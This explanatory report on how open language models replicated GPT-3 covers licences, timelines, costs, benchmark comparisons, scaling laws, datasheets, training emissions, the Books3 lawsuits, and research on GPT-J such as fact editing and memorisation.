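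There is much less evidence of enforcement. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over responsible-use terms by December 2024, despite what they call "perfect test cases". People had used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent, which its licence forbids, but no developer sued them. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that offered such images, but under California's business law rather than a model's licence. Meta sent takedown notices for LLaMA, whose licence repeats OPT-175B's restrictions, but these concerned unauthorised copies, and Meta eventually gave up after people began contesting them.

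Developers would also struggle to discover most violations. McDuff and colleagues write that tools for tracking whether users obey the terms are "severely lacking". Software can detect that a product contains a certain model, but not how customers use the product.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses to forbid. California has combined legislation with licensing in its AI Transparency Act, which at least makes clear who has to act. Providers must require licensees to keep a system's ability to label its output as machine-made, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed that ability.

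Major developers have since differed on whether to restrict how their models are used. In 2025, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma still came with lists of forbidden uses, while Mistral, IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Alibaba released prominent models under ordinary open-source licences. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, restricted the uses of its V3 model but then released R1 under the MIT licence. Meta also does not license Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people or companies based in the European Union.

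Some lawyers have responded to the doubts about copyright with OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for models. LexBlog describes it as giving permission under copyright, patent, database and trade-secret law. If a developer turns out to own none of these rights, users need no permission. That matters little to a developer that chose a permissive licence, but one that relies on restrictions loses its main legal tool.

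Companies sometimes ignore even the light conditions of permissive licences. The MIT licence's main requirement is that people keep the licence file, but according to Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, the Japanese company Rakuten deleted it before launching a model built on a version of DeepSeek V3 in March 2026.

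## How long did it take to match GPT-3, and did any open model do it?

Researchers disagreed about whether any open model of 2022 was as good as GPT-3. The most detailed study of this is Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which he wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in late 2022. Cottier compared GPT-3 with eight similar models and found that DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, had a better one within seven months. But nobody deliberately copied GPT-3 and shared the weights until Meta released OPT-175B, 23 months after OpenAI's paper.

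### Seven months or two years?

The time it took depends on what counts as matching GPT-3:

| Standard | First model to meet it | Months after GPT-3's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Better results, even if the developer told nobody | Gopher (DeepMind), December 2020 | 7 |
| A published model with as many parameters, all in use for every token | PanGu-α (Huawei), April 2021 | 11 |
| A deliberate copy with similar scores, for approved applicants | OPT-175B (Meta), May 2022 | 23 |
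| As much training compute, and weights that anyone can download | BLOOM (BigScience), July 2022 | 25 |
| Clearly better, and weights that anyone can download | None by 15 November 2022 | More than 29 |

The figures of seven and 23 months are not quite comparable, because Cottier dates Gopher from the end of its training and OPT-175B from its announcement. DeepMind did not publish anything about Gopher until December 2021, about 18 months after GPT-3's paper. Meta finished training OPT-175B 19 months after that paper. OPT-175B therefore finished training about a year after Gopher, and was announced about five months after it.

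Parameter count is the least useful standard. Huawei's PanGu-α has 200 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but Cottier estimates that it was trained with about 5 × 10^22 operations, less than a sixth of GPT-3's compute. That is enough to train a model of its size on only about 40 billion tokens of text. Cottier was 90% confident that PanGu-α was worse than GPT-3.

Cottier's own standard for a "GPT-3-like" model was at least 10^23 training operations, about a third as many as GPT-3 used. In his Rethink Priorities study, he named BLOOM and GLM-130B as the only such models he knew of that anyone could easily download, although he also noted that GLM-130B required approval. He seems to have missed YaLM-100B, which meets his compute threshold and came out a few weeks before BLOOM. Including it would barely change the dates, and it performed poorly in English.

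### What the copy cost

Cottier estimated what OpenAI and Meta spent, giving ranges that he was 90% confident contained the true figures:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trial runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
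| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

Faster chips and better use of them explain most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, which can perform at most 125 trillion operations per second, and Meta used the A100, which can perform 312 trillion. Meta also reported using 47% of its chips' top speed, compared with 21% for GPT-3. Each of Meta's chips therefore did about 5.6 times as much work per hour, and the two types cost about the same to rent.

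The totals that include trial runs are much less certain. Cottier assumed, based on his intuition and one expert's opinion, that a project needs about three times the computing of its final run. His team sizes count only the people who helped produce and test the model, judging by the papers' lists of contributions.

Cottier also estimated how far money could make up for inexperience. He thought only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by 2022 with about $2 million for computing, because they would have had to get nearly everything right the first time. Four people with two years' experience between them might have managed it with about $10 million. This rough model helps explain why a falling price did not immediately produce many replications, since few groups with so little experience had $10 million.

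### Did OPT-175B really match GPT-3?

In a Rethink Priorities report, Cottier counted a model as a replication if it had the same design as the original and scored within 2% of it on the same tests. OPT-175B only just qualified because, by his count, it was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average over 14 tests. He admitted that the threshold was somewhat arbitrary.

He soon had doubts, after readers told him that people who had worked with OPT-175B found it much worse than GPT-3, and sometimes worse even than GPT-NeoX-20B. In January 2023 he added a note to the study accepting that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely "significantly worse" overall than GPT-3. He wrote that if he were starting again, he probably would not call OPT-175B a successful replication.

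Stanford's HELM benchmark, however, supports his original judgement. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* gave every model the same prompts and ranked the models by how often each one beat the others. This is fairer than comparing scores from different papers, whose authors often word the tests differently.

| Model | Developer's comparison with GPT-3 | HELM result for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
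| OPT-175B | Similar overall | The most accurate open model |
| GLM-130B | At least as good on a wide range of English tests | In the top ten, behind OPT-175B |
| BLOOM | Compared mainly with OPT-175B instead | Near the bottom of the top ten |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Worse on most tests | Outside the top ten |
| YaLM-100B | None published | Won fewer than a quarter of its comparisons |

The original GPT-3 was also in the top ten. *BLOOM* describes BigScience's model as roughly level with GPT-3 on HELM and behind OPT-175B, which puts Meta's model somewhat ahead of the one it copied. GLM-130B did less well on HELM, although Cottier thought it was probably better than GPT-3. He had spent only about two hours on it and suspected that its developers had picked favourable tests.

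OPT-175B ranked well but did badly on some tests. In Meta's own tests, it was better than GPT-3 at detecting hate speech. But on CivilComments, which HELM uses to test whether models can recognise toxic online comments, it got 50.1% right, about the same as guessing. Its score could also change a lot with the format of a test. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, it scored 79.1% when each possible answer appeared in a separate prompt and 30.2% when all the answers appeared together.

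GPT-3's scores are an unreliable standard for comparison, and a 2% threshold is too fine for measurements that vary this much. When HELM changed only the worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3's score on one set of questions about Wikipedia passages ranged from 0.376 to 0.636 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most models varied much less across the benchmark as a whole, but GPT-3 was one of four exceptions.

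Users who complained about OPT-175B may also have been comparing it with a newer GPT-3. By 2022 OpenAI's customers could use text-davinci-002, an improved version that won more than 90% of its comparisons on HELM. Cottier thought the newer version mattered little, because Meta had compared OPT-175B with the scores OpenAI published in 2020. That is a good reason to accept Meta's comparison, but people who tried both models in late 2022 were probably using the newer GPT-3.

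OPT-175B therefore matched the 2020 version of GPT-3 on standard tests, about as closely as anyone could measure. The reports that it was less useful in practice are anecdotal, but they deserve some weight because benchmarks miss much of what people want from a model. None of the open models matched the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI was selling when they were released.

### Why models of the same size differed

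OpenAI's newer model, text-davinci-002, had the advantage of instruction tuning, which the large open models lacked. Instruction tuning teaches a model to do what a user asks through further training on written instructions and often on people's ratings of the answers. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, text-davinci-002 scored 62.0% on questions designed to catch common misconceptions. The runner-up, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scored 36.2%.

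Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model, which was also trained to follow instructions, came third overall, close behind a Microsoft and Nvidia model ten times its size. These are only two examples, from companies that disclosed little about their training, so instruction tuning may not fully explain their results. According to EleutherAI, one of its members set up a separate group, CarperAI, in spring 2022 because nobody in the open-source world was directly attempting models of this kind.

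The open models were better than the closed ones at predicting ordinary text. GPT-NeoX-20B, GPT-J, BLOOM and two versions of OPT consistently had the lowest prediction errors on three collections of English writing in HELM. Some of these models had trained on one of the collections, the Pile, but they also did well on tweets and on English from around the world. The open models did not do as well at answering questions.

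The amount of training text matters as well as the number of parameters. In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a study of how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between the two. They concluded that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters, and it did much better than Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3.

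They summarised their experiments in a formula for a model's loss, or prediction error:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the error that would remain however large the model and its training text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. For GPT-3, with N = 175 billion and D = 300 billion, the formula gives:

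1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00

The limited amount of text adds 0.25, while the limited number of parameters adds only 0.06, so even an infinitely large model would have done little better without more text.

Cottier used the formula to find the model that should match GPT-3's loss with the least compute. It would have about 15 billion parameters, train on 1.17 trillion tokens and take 1.05 × 10^23 operations, a third of GPT-3's compute. That is 78 tokens per parameter, far more than Chinchilla's 20, because this formula gives smaller models than Hoffmann and colleagues' other methods do. With 20 tokens per parameter, the same formula gives about 32 billion parameters and 640 billion tokens. That model would need about 2.5 times less compute than GPT-3 instead of three times less, so the compute estimate does not depend much on which ratio is right.

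The open groups had mostly copied GPT-3's proportions:

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Compute compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 1.7 | 100% |
| BLOOM | 2.1 | 123% |
| YaLM-100B | 3.0 | 57% |
| GLM-130B | 3.1 | 99% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 to 24 | 15% to 18% |

Only GPT-NeoX-20B came close to Chinchilla's ratio of training tokens to parameters. EleutherAI called it the first language model with the best ratio, but said this was "completely by happenstance", because the group had kept training only while the model was still improving. Chinchilla's formula predicts a loss of about 2.04 for the model, not far above GPT-3's, with less than a fifth of the compute. Its scores were further behind GPT-3's than the predicted loss suggests, particularly on general knowledge, where large models tend to do well.

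The formula also doesn't account for what the text contains. It predicts a slightly lower loss for BLOOM than for GPT-3, but BLOOM was no better in English because most of its training text was in other languages or code. OPT-175B and GPT-3 were almost the same size and were trained on almost the same amount of text, so any difference between them must come from the choice of text or from problems in training.

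### What held the open groups back

EleutherAI set out to "make an open source GPT-3 for everyone to use", according to VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*. It had to guess at some of the design because OpenAI had not released all the details. The model it finished in January 2022 had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. Black and colleagues believed it was the largest model of its type with public weights at the time.

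Hardware was the main obstacle. Rethink Priorities estimates that a typical project of this kind spent about 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, with a range of 3 to 81 times. Collecting raw text on the scale of GPT-3's would have cost around $660,000, a small part of the total. EleutherAI paid for almost none of its computing, so it depended on what CoreWeave could supply. Connor Leahy told people who kept asking for a date that the "hardware shortage is just brutal" and that EleutherAI's members all had day jobs.

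Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, later estimated a 40–50% chance that the volunteers had the skill to build a full-size model, given enough GPUs. Cottier suspected that this was too optimistic because a larger run would have brought new problems, but he still gave them more than a 20% chance of finishing by February 2022.

Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI's volunteers would have finished about two months sooner and Meta about two weeks sooner. Nvidia and Microsoft partly made up for the missing code by releasing free tools for training large models, which EleutherAI, BigScience and Meta all used to some extent.

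After February 2022 EleutherAI also ran short of people. It described an "exodus" of its leaders to paid jobs. Ben Wang, who had written GPT-J's training code, and Leo Gao, one of the group's founders, both joined OpenAI. Stella Biderman concluded that it was extremely difficult to keep volunteers after teaching them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

Some members, including Leahy, had also become wary of speeding up AI development. This may have reduced enthusiasm for a larger model, but EleutherAI's retrospective puts more weight on practical problems and other developers' releases. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was only in a three-way tie for sixth place among freely available models.

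### Was OpenAI only six months ahead?

In mid-2021 EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* cited an OpenAI estimate that the company was at best about six months ahead of replications, but did not explain how OpenAI had reached it. The estimate would have been about right for GPT-2, since the Brown University students published their copy six months after OpenAI announced the model, but GPT-3 took roughly a hundred times as much compute.

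For GPT-3, the estimate is close only if it means the time until one rich competitor had an equally good model in private. DeepMind's Gopher was ready seven months after the GPT-3 paper. But Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 had finished training in October 2019, which would put OpenAI 14 months ahead of DeepMind and more than two years ahead of any copy that outsiders could obtain.

This weakens EleutherAI's argument that withholding the weights was futile. Cottier found nine other GPT-3-like models that came before OPT-175B, and none of their developers had made the weights widely available. All the GPT-3-like models he found up to September 2022 came from AI companies with more than $10 million or from collaborations that included such a company. OpenAI's decision did not stop DeepMind or Google from building their own, but it kept the weights of such a model from nearly everyone else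 for about two years.

EleutherAI had better support for its argument that the paper itself revealed a great deal. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the biggest factor that sped up similar projects. DeepMind and Google already had the staff and the machines, and mainly needed to learn how useful such a large model would be. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had not published its results on GPT-3 and on scaling, another developer would have taken about six months longer (range one to 18 months) to discover the same thing. The paper therefore helped a few large companies, whereas a release of the weights would have mostly helped people who could not afford to train a model.

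### The gap since 2022

At the end of 2022, the best open model on each of HELM's main tests was usually within five points of the best closed or API-only model. Open models were further behind on tests that require a lot of knowledge and on ranking search results. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* warns that the comparison leaves out some strong private models, including Gopher, Chinchilla and Google's PaLM, so the true gap was probably larger.

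Meta's LLaMA, which matched or beat GPT-3 on many tests, leaked in March 2023, 33 months after GPT-3's paper. The leak made it available to anyone willing to ignore the licence, though by then OpenAI had better models.

Mozilla's 2026 estimate puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones on average. That is much shorter than the two years between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, although an open model can count toward Mozilla's estimate without copying a particular closed model. This kind of comparison also can't include unannounced models, so one made in early 2021 would have missed Gopher.

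## What did the groups document about data, models and emissions?

The groups that tried to match GPT-3 disclosed much more about their models than OpenAI had about its own. Several used two standard documents, the datasheet and the model card, which researchers had proposed in 2018 for machine learning in general.

### Where datasheets and model cards came from

Timnit Gebru and colleagues borrowed the idea for *Datasheets for Datasets* from the electronics industry, where a component comes with a sheet giving its test results and recommended uses. Datasets had no equivalent, so a developer could train a system on text or photographs without knowing who had gathered them, whom they left out, or whether the people in them had consented to being included. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, what uses it suits,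 and who will distribute and maintain it.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru, then proposed a short document to accompany a finished model in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card lists the intended uses, the uses the developer advises against, and test results broken down by groups such as age or sex. An overall average can hide serious failures for one group. For example, if a face-recognition program is right for 99% of men and 65% of women, and four-fifths of the test photographs show men, its overall accuracy is still about 92%.

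Both documents are meant to stop people from misusing data or models out of ignorance. They are voluntary, and nobody has to check the answers.

### What the groups filled in

| | GPT-NeoX-20B | OPT-175B | BLOOM | GLM-130B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | On Hugging Face | In the paper | On Hugging Face | Not in the paper |
| Datasheet | Yes, for the Pile | In the paper | Cards for individual datasets | Not in the paper |
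| Sources of the training text | All named | All named | All named | Main collections named |
| Access to the training text | Anyone, until 2023 | None from Meta | Part of it, with conditions | The English part, through the Pile |
| Tests for bias or toxicity | None in the paper | Several | Stereotypes | Several |
| Training energy and emissions | Both | Emissions only | Both, in detail | Both |

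Groups that completed the standard documents did not always disclose more. Meta completed a datasheet and a model card for OPT-175B but did not release the training text it had assembled. Tsinghua's GLM-130B paper includes neither document, but it reports the energy used in training, which Meta did not.

Meta's list of sources was still useful. Zhang and colleagues named the eight of the Pile's 22 parts that they had used. They said they had dropped some of the others because those made the gradients spike in trials with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They also warned that the Pile was "particularly full of duplicate documents" and advised future users to remove them. The list also gives the size of the collection, 180 billion tokens, so a reader can work out that a training run of 300 billion tokens went through the text about 1.7 times.

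Other answers in the same datasheet gave outsiders very little information. Asked how it had collected the data, Meta answered that it "was downloaded from the internet". In one section, Meta acknowledged that some of the documents relate to people. In the next, it answered "No" to the same question and marked the questions about notice and consent as not applicable, although much of the text was conversations people had written on Reddit. Gebru and colleagues most needed developers to think about these questions, and Meta's answers suggest that somebody filled in the datasheet as a formality.

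Zhang and colleagues wrote in their paper that the usual practice was to feed a model as much data as possible with minimal selection, and that training data needed more scrutiny even with the datasheets and model cards.

### How to estimate a model's emissions

To estimate the emissions from training, developers work out how much electricity the run used and multiply it by the carbon intensity of the grid, which is the amount of carbon dioxide released for each unit of electricity:

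emissions = GPU hours × power per GPU × carbon intensity

Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, did this for BLOOM. They couldn't track the GPUs' power use throughout the run, so they used the A100's rated maximum of 400 watts:

1,082,990 hours × 0.4 kW ≈ 433,200 kWh

433,200 kWh × 57 g per kWh ≈ 24.7 tonnes

This figure covers only running the processors. Cooling, networks and servers that were switched on but idle added 14.6 tonnes, and manufacturing the equipment added 11.2, bringing the total to 50.5 tonnes. To estimate the manufacturing share, Luccioni and colleagues spread the emissions from making each server and GPU over six years of use and assigned BLOOM a portion based on the hours it used.

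Even this careful estimate may be a little high. Luccioni and colleagues measured the cluster's total power draw during training at 200 kilowatts. Over the roughly 2,820 hours implied by the GPU count, that comes to 564,000 kWh, or 32 tonnes, while their figures for the GPUs and idle power add up to 39 tonnes. They had combined a measured value for idle power with a rated maximum for the GPUs. Using the measured total and including manufacture would give about 43 tonnes.

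BigScience's trials and tests used more electricity than the final run. *BLOOM* reports that running the processors for the whole workshop emitted 66.3 tonnes, 37% of them from the final model. Luccioni and colleagues put the workshop's total at 123.8 tonnes, including hardware and idle power. However, they seem to have added the 73.3 tonnes for hardware and idle power to the final model's 50.5 tonnes instead of the workshop's 66.3. The corrected total would be about 140 tonnes.

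### Why the figures can't simply be ranked

Zhang and colleagues put OPT-175B's emissions at 75 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, compared with 500 for GPT-3 and an estimated 380 for DeepMind's Gopher. Including trials and downtime roughly doubled the OPT-175B figure. Meta had not published OPT's electricity use, so Luccioni and colleagues inferred it. The table includes the other groups' figures.

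| Model | Electricity (MWh) | Carbon intensity (g per kWh) | Emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1,287 | 429 | 502, or 552 with data-centre overhead |
| Gopher | 1,066 | 330 | 352, or 380 with overhead |
| OPT-175B | 324 | 231 | 75 |
| BLOOM | 433 | 57 | 25, or 50 with idle power and manufacture |
| GLM-130B | 442 | 581 | 257 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 66 | 479 | 32, including trials and tests |

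BLOOM and GLM-130B used almost the same amount of electricity, but GLM-130B's emissions were ten times as high, mainly because of the local grid. BLOOM was trained in France, which gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, while the Tsinghua group's grid emitted much more carbon per unit of electricity. The difference is a good reason to train a model in France, but it doesn't show that BigScience trained more efficiently.

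*LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its next family of models, corrects for this by assuming that every model ran on the average American grid, at 385 grams per kWh. The paper's formula gives 27 tonnes for BLOOM and 82 for OPT on the grids they actually used. On the American grid, the same electricity would produce about 182 tonnes for BLOOM and 137 for OPT, which reverses their order. A cleaner grid also accounts for part of the saving Meta claimed for OPT-175B. Zhang and colleagues wrote that they had developed the model with a seventh of GPT-3's carbon footprint, but the table implies that it used about a quarter of GPT-3's electricity.

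The estimates also differ in what they include. Gopher's 380 tonnes include the data centre's overhead, such as cooling, while OPT's 75 do not. GPT-3's electricity figure appears to include overhead too, because multiplying it by the carbon intensity gives 552 tonnes. EleutherAI's total includes trials and tests, which most of the others leave out.

Energy estimates also depend on the power assumed for each GPU. Black and colleagues reported 43.9 MWh for GPT-NeoX-20B's main run of 1,830 hours, which works out at 250 watts for each of its 96 GPUs. At the 400 watts that Luccioni and colleagues assumed for the same type of GPU, the run would have used 70 MWh. Black and colleagues had tracked their energy use because a widely quoted 2019 emissions estimate of 284 tonnes had come to be treated as typical of language models. They pointed out that the estimate was for an automated search through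 many designs, so it wasn't comparable with an ordinary training run.

Outsiders who don't know where a model was trained or how the electricity was generated can badly misjudge its emissions. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) put BLOOM's at 220 tonnes, far from the published figure, because of its assumptions about both. Most of its other estimates were much closer to the published ones. The most useful figure a developer can publish is therefore the electricity use, with a note of what it includes, so that others can calculate the emissions themselves.

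None of these totals includes emissions from use after release. Luccioni and colleagues ran BLOOM as an online service for about 18 days, during which it answered about 231,000 requests and emitted about 19 kilograms a day. Roughly three-quarters of the electricity was used to keep the model in memory. Nobody can add up the emissions from all use of an open model, because it can run on thousands of machines unknown to its developer.

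### The books in the Pile

EleutherAI's openness about its training text had legal consequences. Books3, one part of the Pile, held nearly 200,000 books from the file-sharing site Bibliotik. Shawn Presser compiled it in 2020 to give small groups the kind of text that large companies had. The paper *The Pile* named the source and included a table showing that the books' authors had not consented.

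In August 2023 the journalist Alex Reisner identified many of the books in Books3 and their authors for The Atlantic, which later let writers search for their names. The same month, the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders, got the site that hosted the Pile to remove Books3. Hugging Face also disabled its copy. The removals did not affect copies people had already downloaded or models they had already trained. Nobody could identify the books in GPT-3's training data this way or have them taken down, because OpenAI had described its two book collections only as Books1 and Books2.

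Writers also sued companies that had trained on Books3:

- Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta in July 2023. The LLaMA paper had listed Books3 among its sources. In June 2025 a judge ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books, but he warned that such training would often be illegal.
- Mike Huckabee and others sued Meta, Microsoft, Bloomberg and EleutherAI itself in October 2023. They later dropped their claims against EleutherAI.
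- Three writers sued Anthropic in August 2024 and cited its use of the Pile. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, as Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The payment was for books from two other pirate libraries, because the judge had refused to allow a class action over Books3.

These cases gave developers a strong reason to disclose less. Eleven days after Kadrey and the others sued, Meta released Llama 2 and described its training text only as a new mix of publicly available data. Meta may well have settled on that wording before the lawsuit, but any company could see that naming its sources had helped the plaintiffs. In 2025, EleutherAI argued that the lawsuits had made companies more secretive without much changing where they got their data.

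EleutherAI responded by collecting text it had a right to share. In June 2025, with the University of Toronto, Hugging Face and other partners, it released the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, but worse than newer models trained on far more text.

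This is good evidence that a developer could have built a useful small model without pirated books, but weaker evidence about the largest models, which need more text than the Common Pile contains. People sometimes upload work they don't own under an open licence, so the team left out some sources. Because the contents are public, authors can look for any mistakes that remain.

### Did the habits last?

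The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers started in 2023, scores large AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Hugging Face, assessed on BLOOMZ, was among the four highest scorers in the first edition. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in the third and latest edition (December 2025).

The averages are a poor guide to the trend because the method kept changing. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports instead of relying on public information, and companies disclosed new information in response. In 2025 the researchers replaced many of the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several harder to satisfy. The list of companies also changed.

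Cases where a company stopped publishing something are more persuasive. Wan and colleagues report that AI21 Labs disclosed its model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score halved, and it fell from first to last among the six companies in all three editions.

Whether a developer releases its model weights no longer indicates much about what else it discloses. IBM and AI21 Labs, which release their weights, averaged 81 points, but the more influential open developers DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

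Model cards have lasted better than datasheets. Most companies still publish tests of their models' capabilities and risks, though often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. Training data is among the subjects they disclose least. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately reported how much its training text overlapped with its test questions, though OpenAI had tried to measure this for GPT-3 in 2020.

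Some projects outside these companies still publish everything. Mozilla cites a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

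## What safety and interpretability research was done on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B?

In 2022 Black and colleagues supported their case for releasing GPT-NeoX-20B by listing research that earlier public models had made possible. Three of the listed works that became well known examined how a model stores facts, how much of its training text it can recite, and how often it repeats popular myths. All three used GPT-J, as did much of the later work. GPT-NeoX-20B appears in fewer of the best-known studies, probably because experiments that can run on one graphics card with GPT-J need at least two with GPT-NeoX-20B.

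### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

A language model given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" will usually continue with "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) examined where the model stores that fact and whether it can be changed without retraining.

They looked for it with a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times. In the first run, the researchers save every vector the model calculates. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model loses track of the subject. In the third, they keep the noise but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carried much of the missing information:

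effect of a vector = P(Seattle, with noise and that vector restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. On average, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points, and restoring a single vector in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of them. That vector belonged to the last token of the subject's name, such as the "le" in "Needle". Most of the effect came from the feed-forward steps in the middle layers. They concluded that these steps look up what the model has learned about a subject when it reaches the end of the name.

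To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats part of a feed-forward step as a lookup table, in which a vector k identifies the subject and a table of weights W turns it into a vector v that carries facts about the subject. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Find k by averaging the vectors that the model produces when "Space Needle" follows each of 50 short random texts.
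2. Search for a v that makes the model answer "Paris" but barely changes its predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that it remains a tower.
3. Change W so that k now produces v.

The last step has an exact formula:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying the new table by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which equals v. C summarises the vectors that ordinary Wikipedia text produces at this point in the model. Using the inverse of C steers the change away from directions that many other subjects share, which limits the damage to other facts.

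ROME changes one fact at a time. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended it into MEMIT, which can change thousands of facts at once. MEMIT calculates the changes for all the facts together and spreads them over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). Making 10,000 edits took about seven and a half hours.

The table shows how well the methods performed on false statements such as the one about Paris. An edit succeeds if the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the true one. The new answer should still be more likely when the question is reworded, but the edit should not change answers about similar subjects, such as other buildings in Seattle.

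| Model and method | Edits | New answer preferred (%) | Same, with different wording (%) | Similar subjects still right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 0 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning of one layer | 1 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 1 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 10,000, one after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 10,000 together | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
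| GPT-NeoX-20B, MEMIT | 10,000 together | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 |

These results are impressive, but the edits do not carry over to every statement of the same fact. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is in" does not change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit. Keeping a model's facts up to date would also require repeated edits, and the damage from these accumulates. When *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J repeatedly instead of in one batch, the model broke down after about 1,400 edits.

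### Does finding a fact tell you where to change it?

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to choose which layers to edit, and took the edits' success as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. Hase and colleagues tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly. For each fact, they compared how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well ROME worked when applied to that layer.

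The tracing results and ROME's success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME worked almost perfectly at nearly every layer tested, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

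Hase and colleagues suggest this is possible because a model adds information layer by layer, so a large enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and editing them in a way designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Even in that last case, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

Despite this objection, tracing still shows where information about the subject passes through the model, and feed-forward steps in the early and middle layers remain good places to edit on average. But if researchers can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't hold it, a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact was stored. This matters for safety because much of the hope for interpretability is that people who understand how a model produces a bad behaviour will know how to remove it.

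The exchange also shows why a shared model is useful. Hase did this work as a student researcher at Google, which had larger models of its own. Because he and his colleagues used GPT-J and the same set of facts, they could test the earlier claim directly. They got similar results on GPT-2 XL.

Later researchers took the objection seriously. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) still used GPT-J, but chose the second to fourth layers by trying different ones. Others have worked on detecting edits, since somebody could use these methods to plant falsehoods in a model and then share it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) identifies the edited layer from the distinctive pattern that ROME leaves in the weights. By 2026 researchers no longer needed GPT-J for this kind of work. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies editing methods to moral judgements, used GPT-2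 XL and Meta's Llama 2.

### How much of the Pile can GPT-J recite?

A model that repeats its training text word for word can reveal private information or reproduce copyrighted work. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this happens. The researchers gave the model a passage from its training text without the last 50 tokens and checked whether its most likely continuation matched them exactly. Fifty tokens of the Pile is about 25 words, so a match is rarely a coincidence.

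"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" estimated that GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of the Pile. An earlier study of GPT-2 had found only 600 memorised passages in 40 gigabytes of training text, or 0.00000015%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier researchers did not have GPT-2's training text. They had to generate text from the model and search for matches by hand, which misses most of what a model has memorised.

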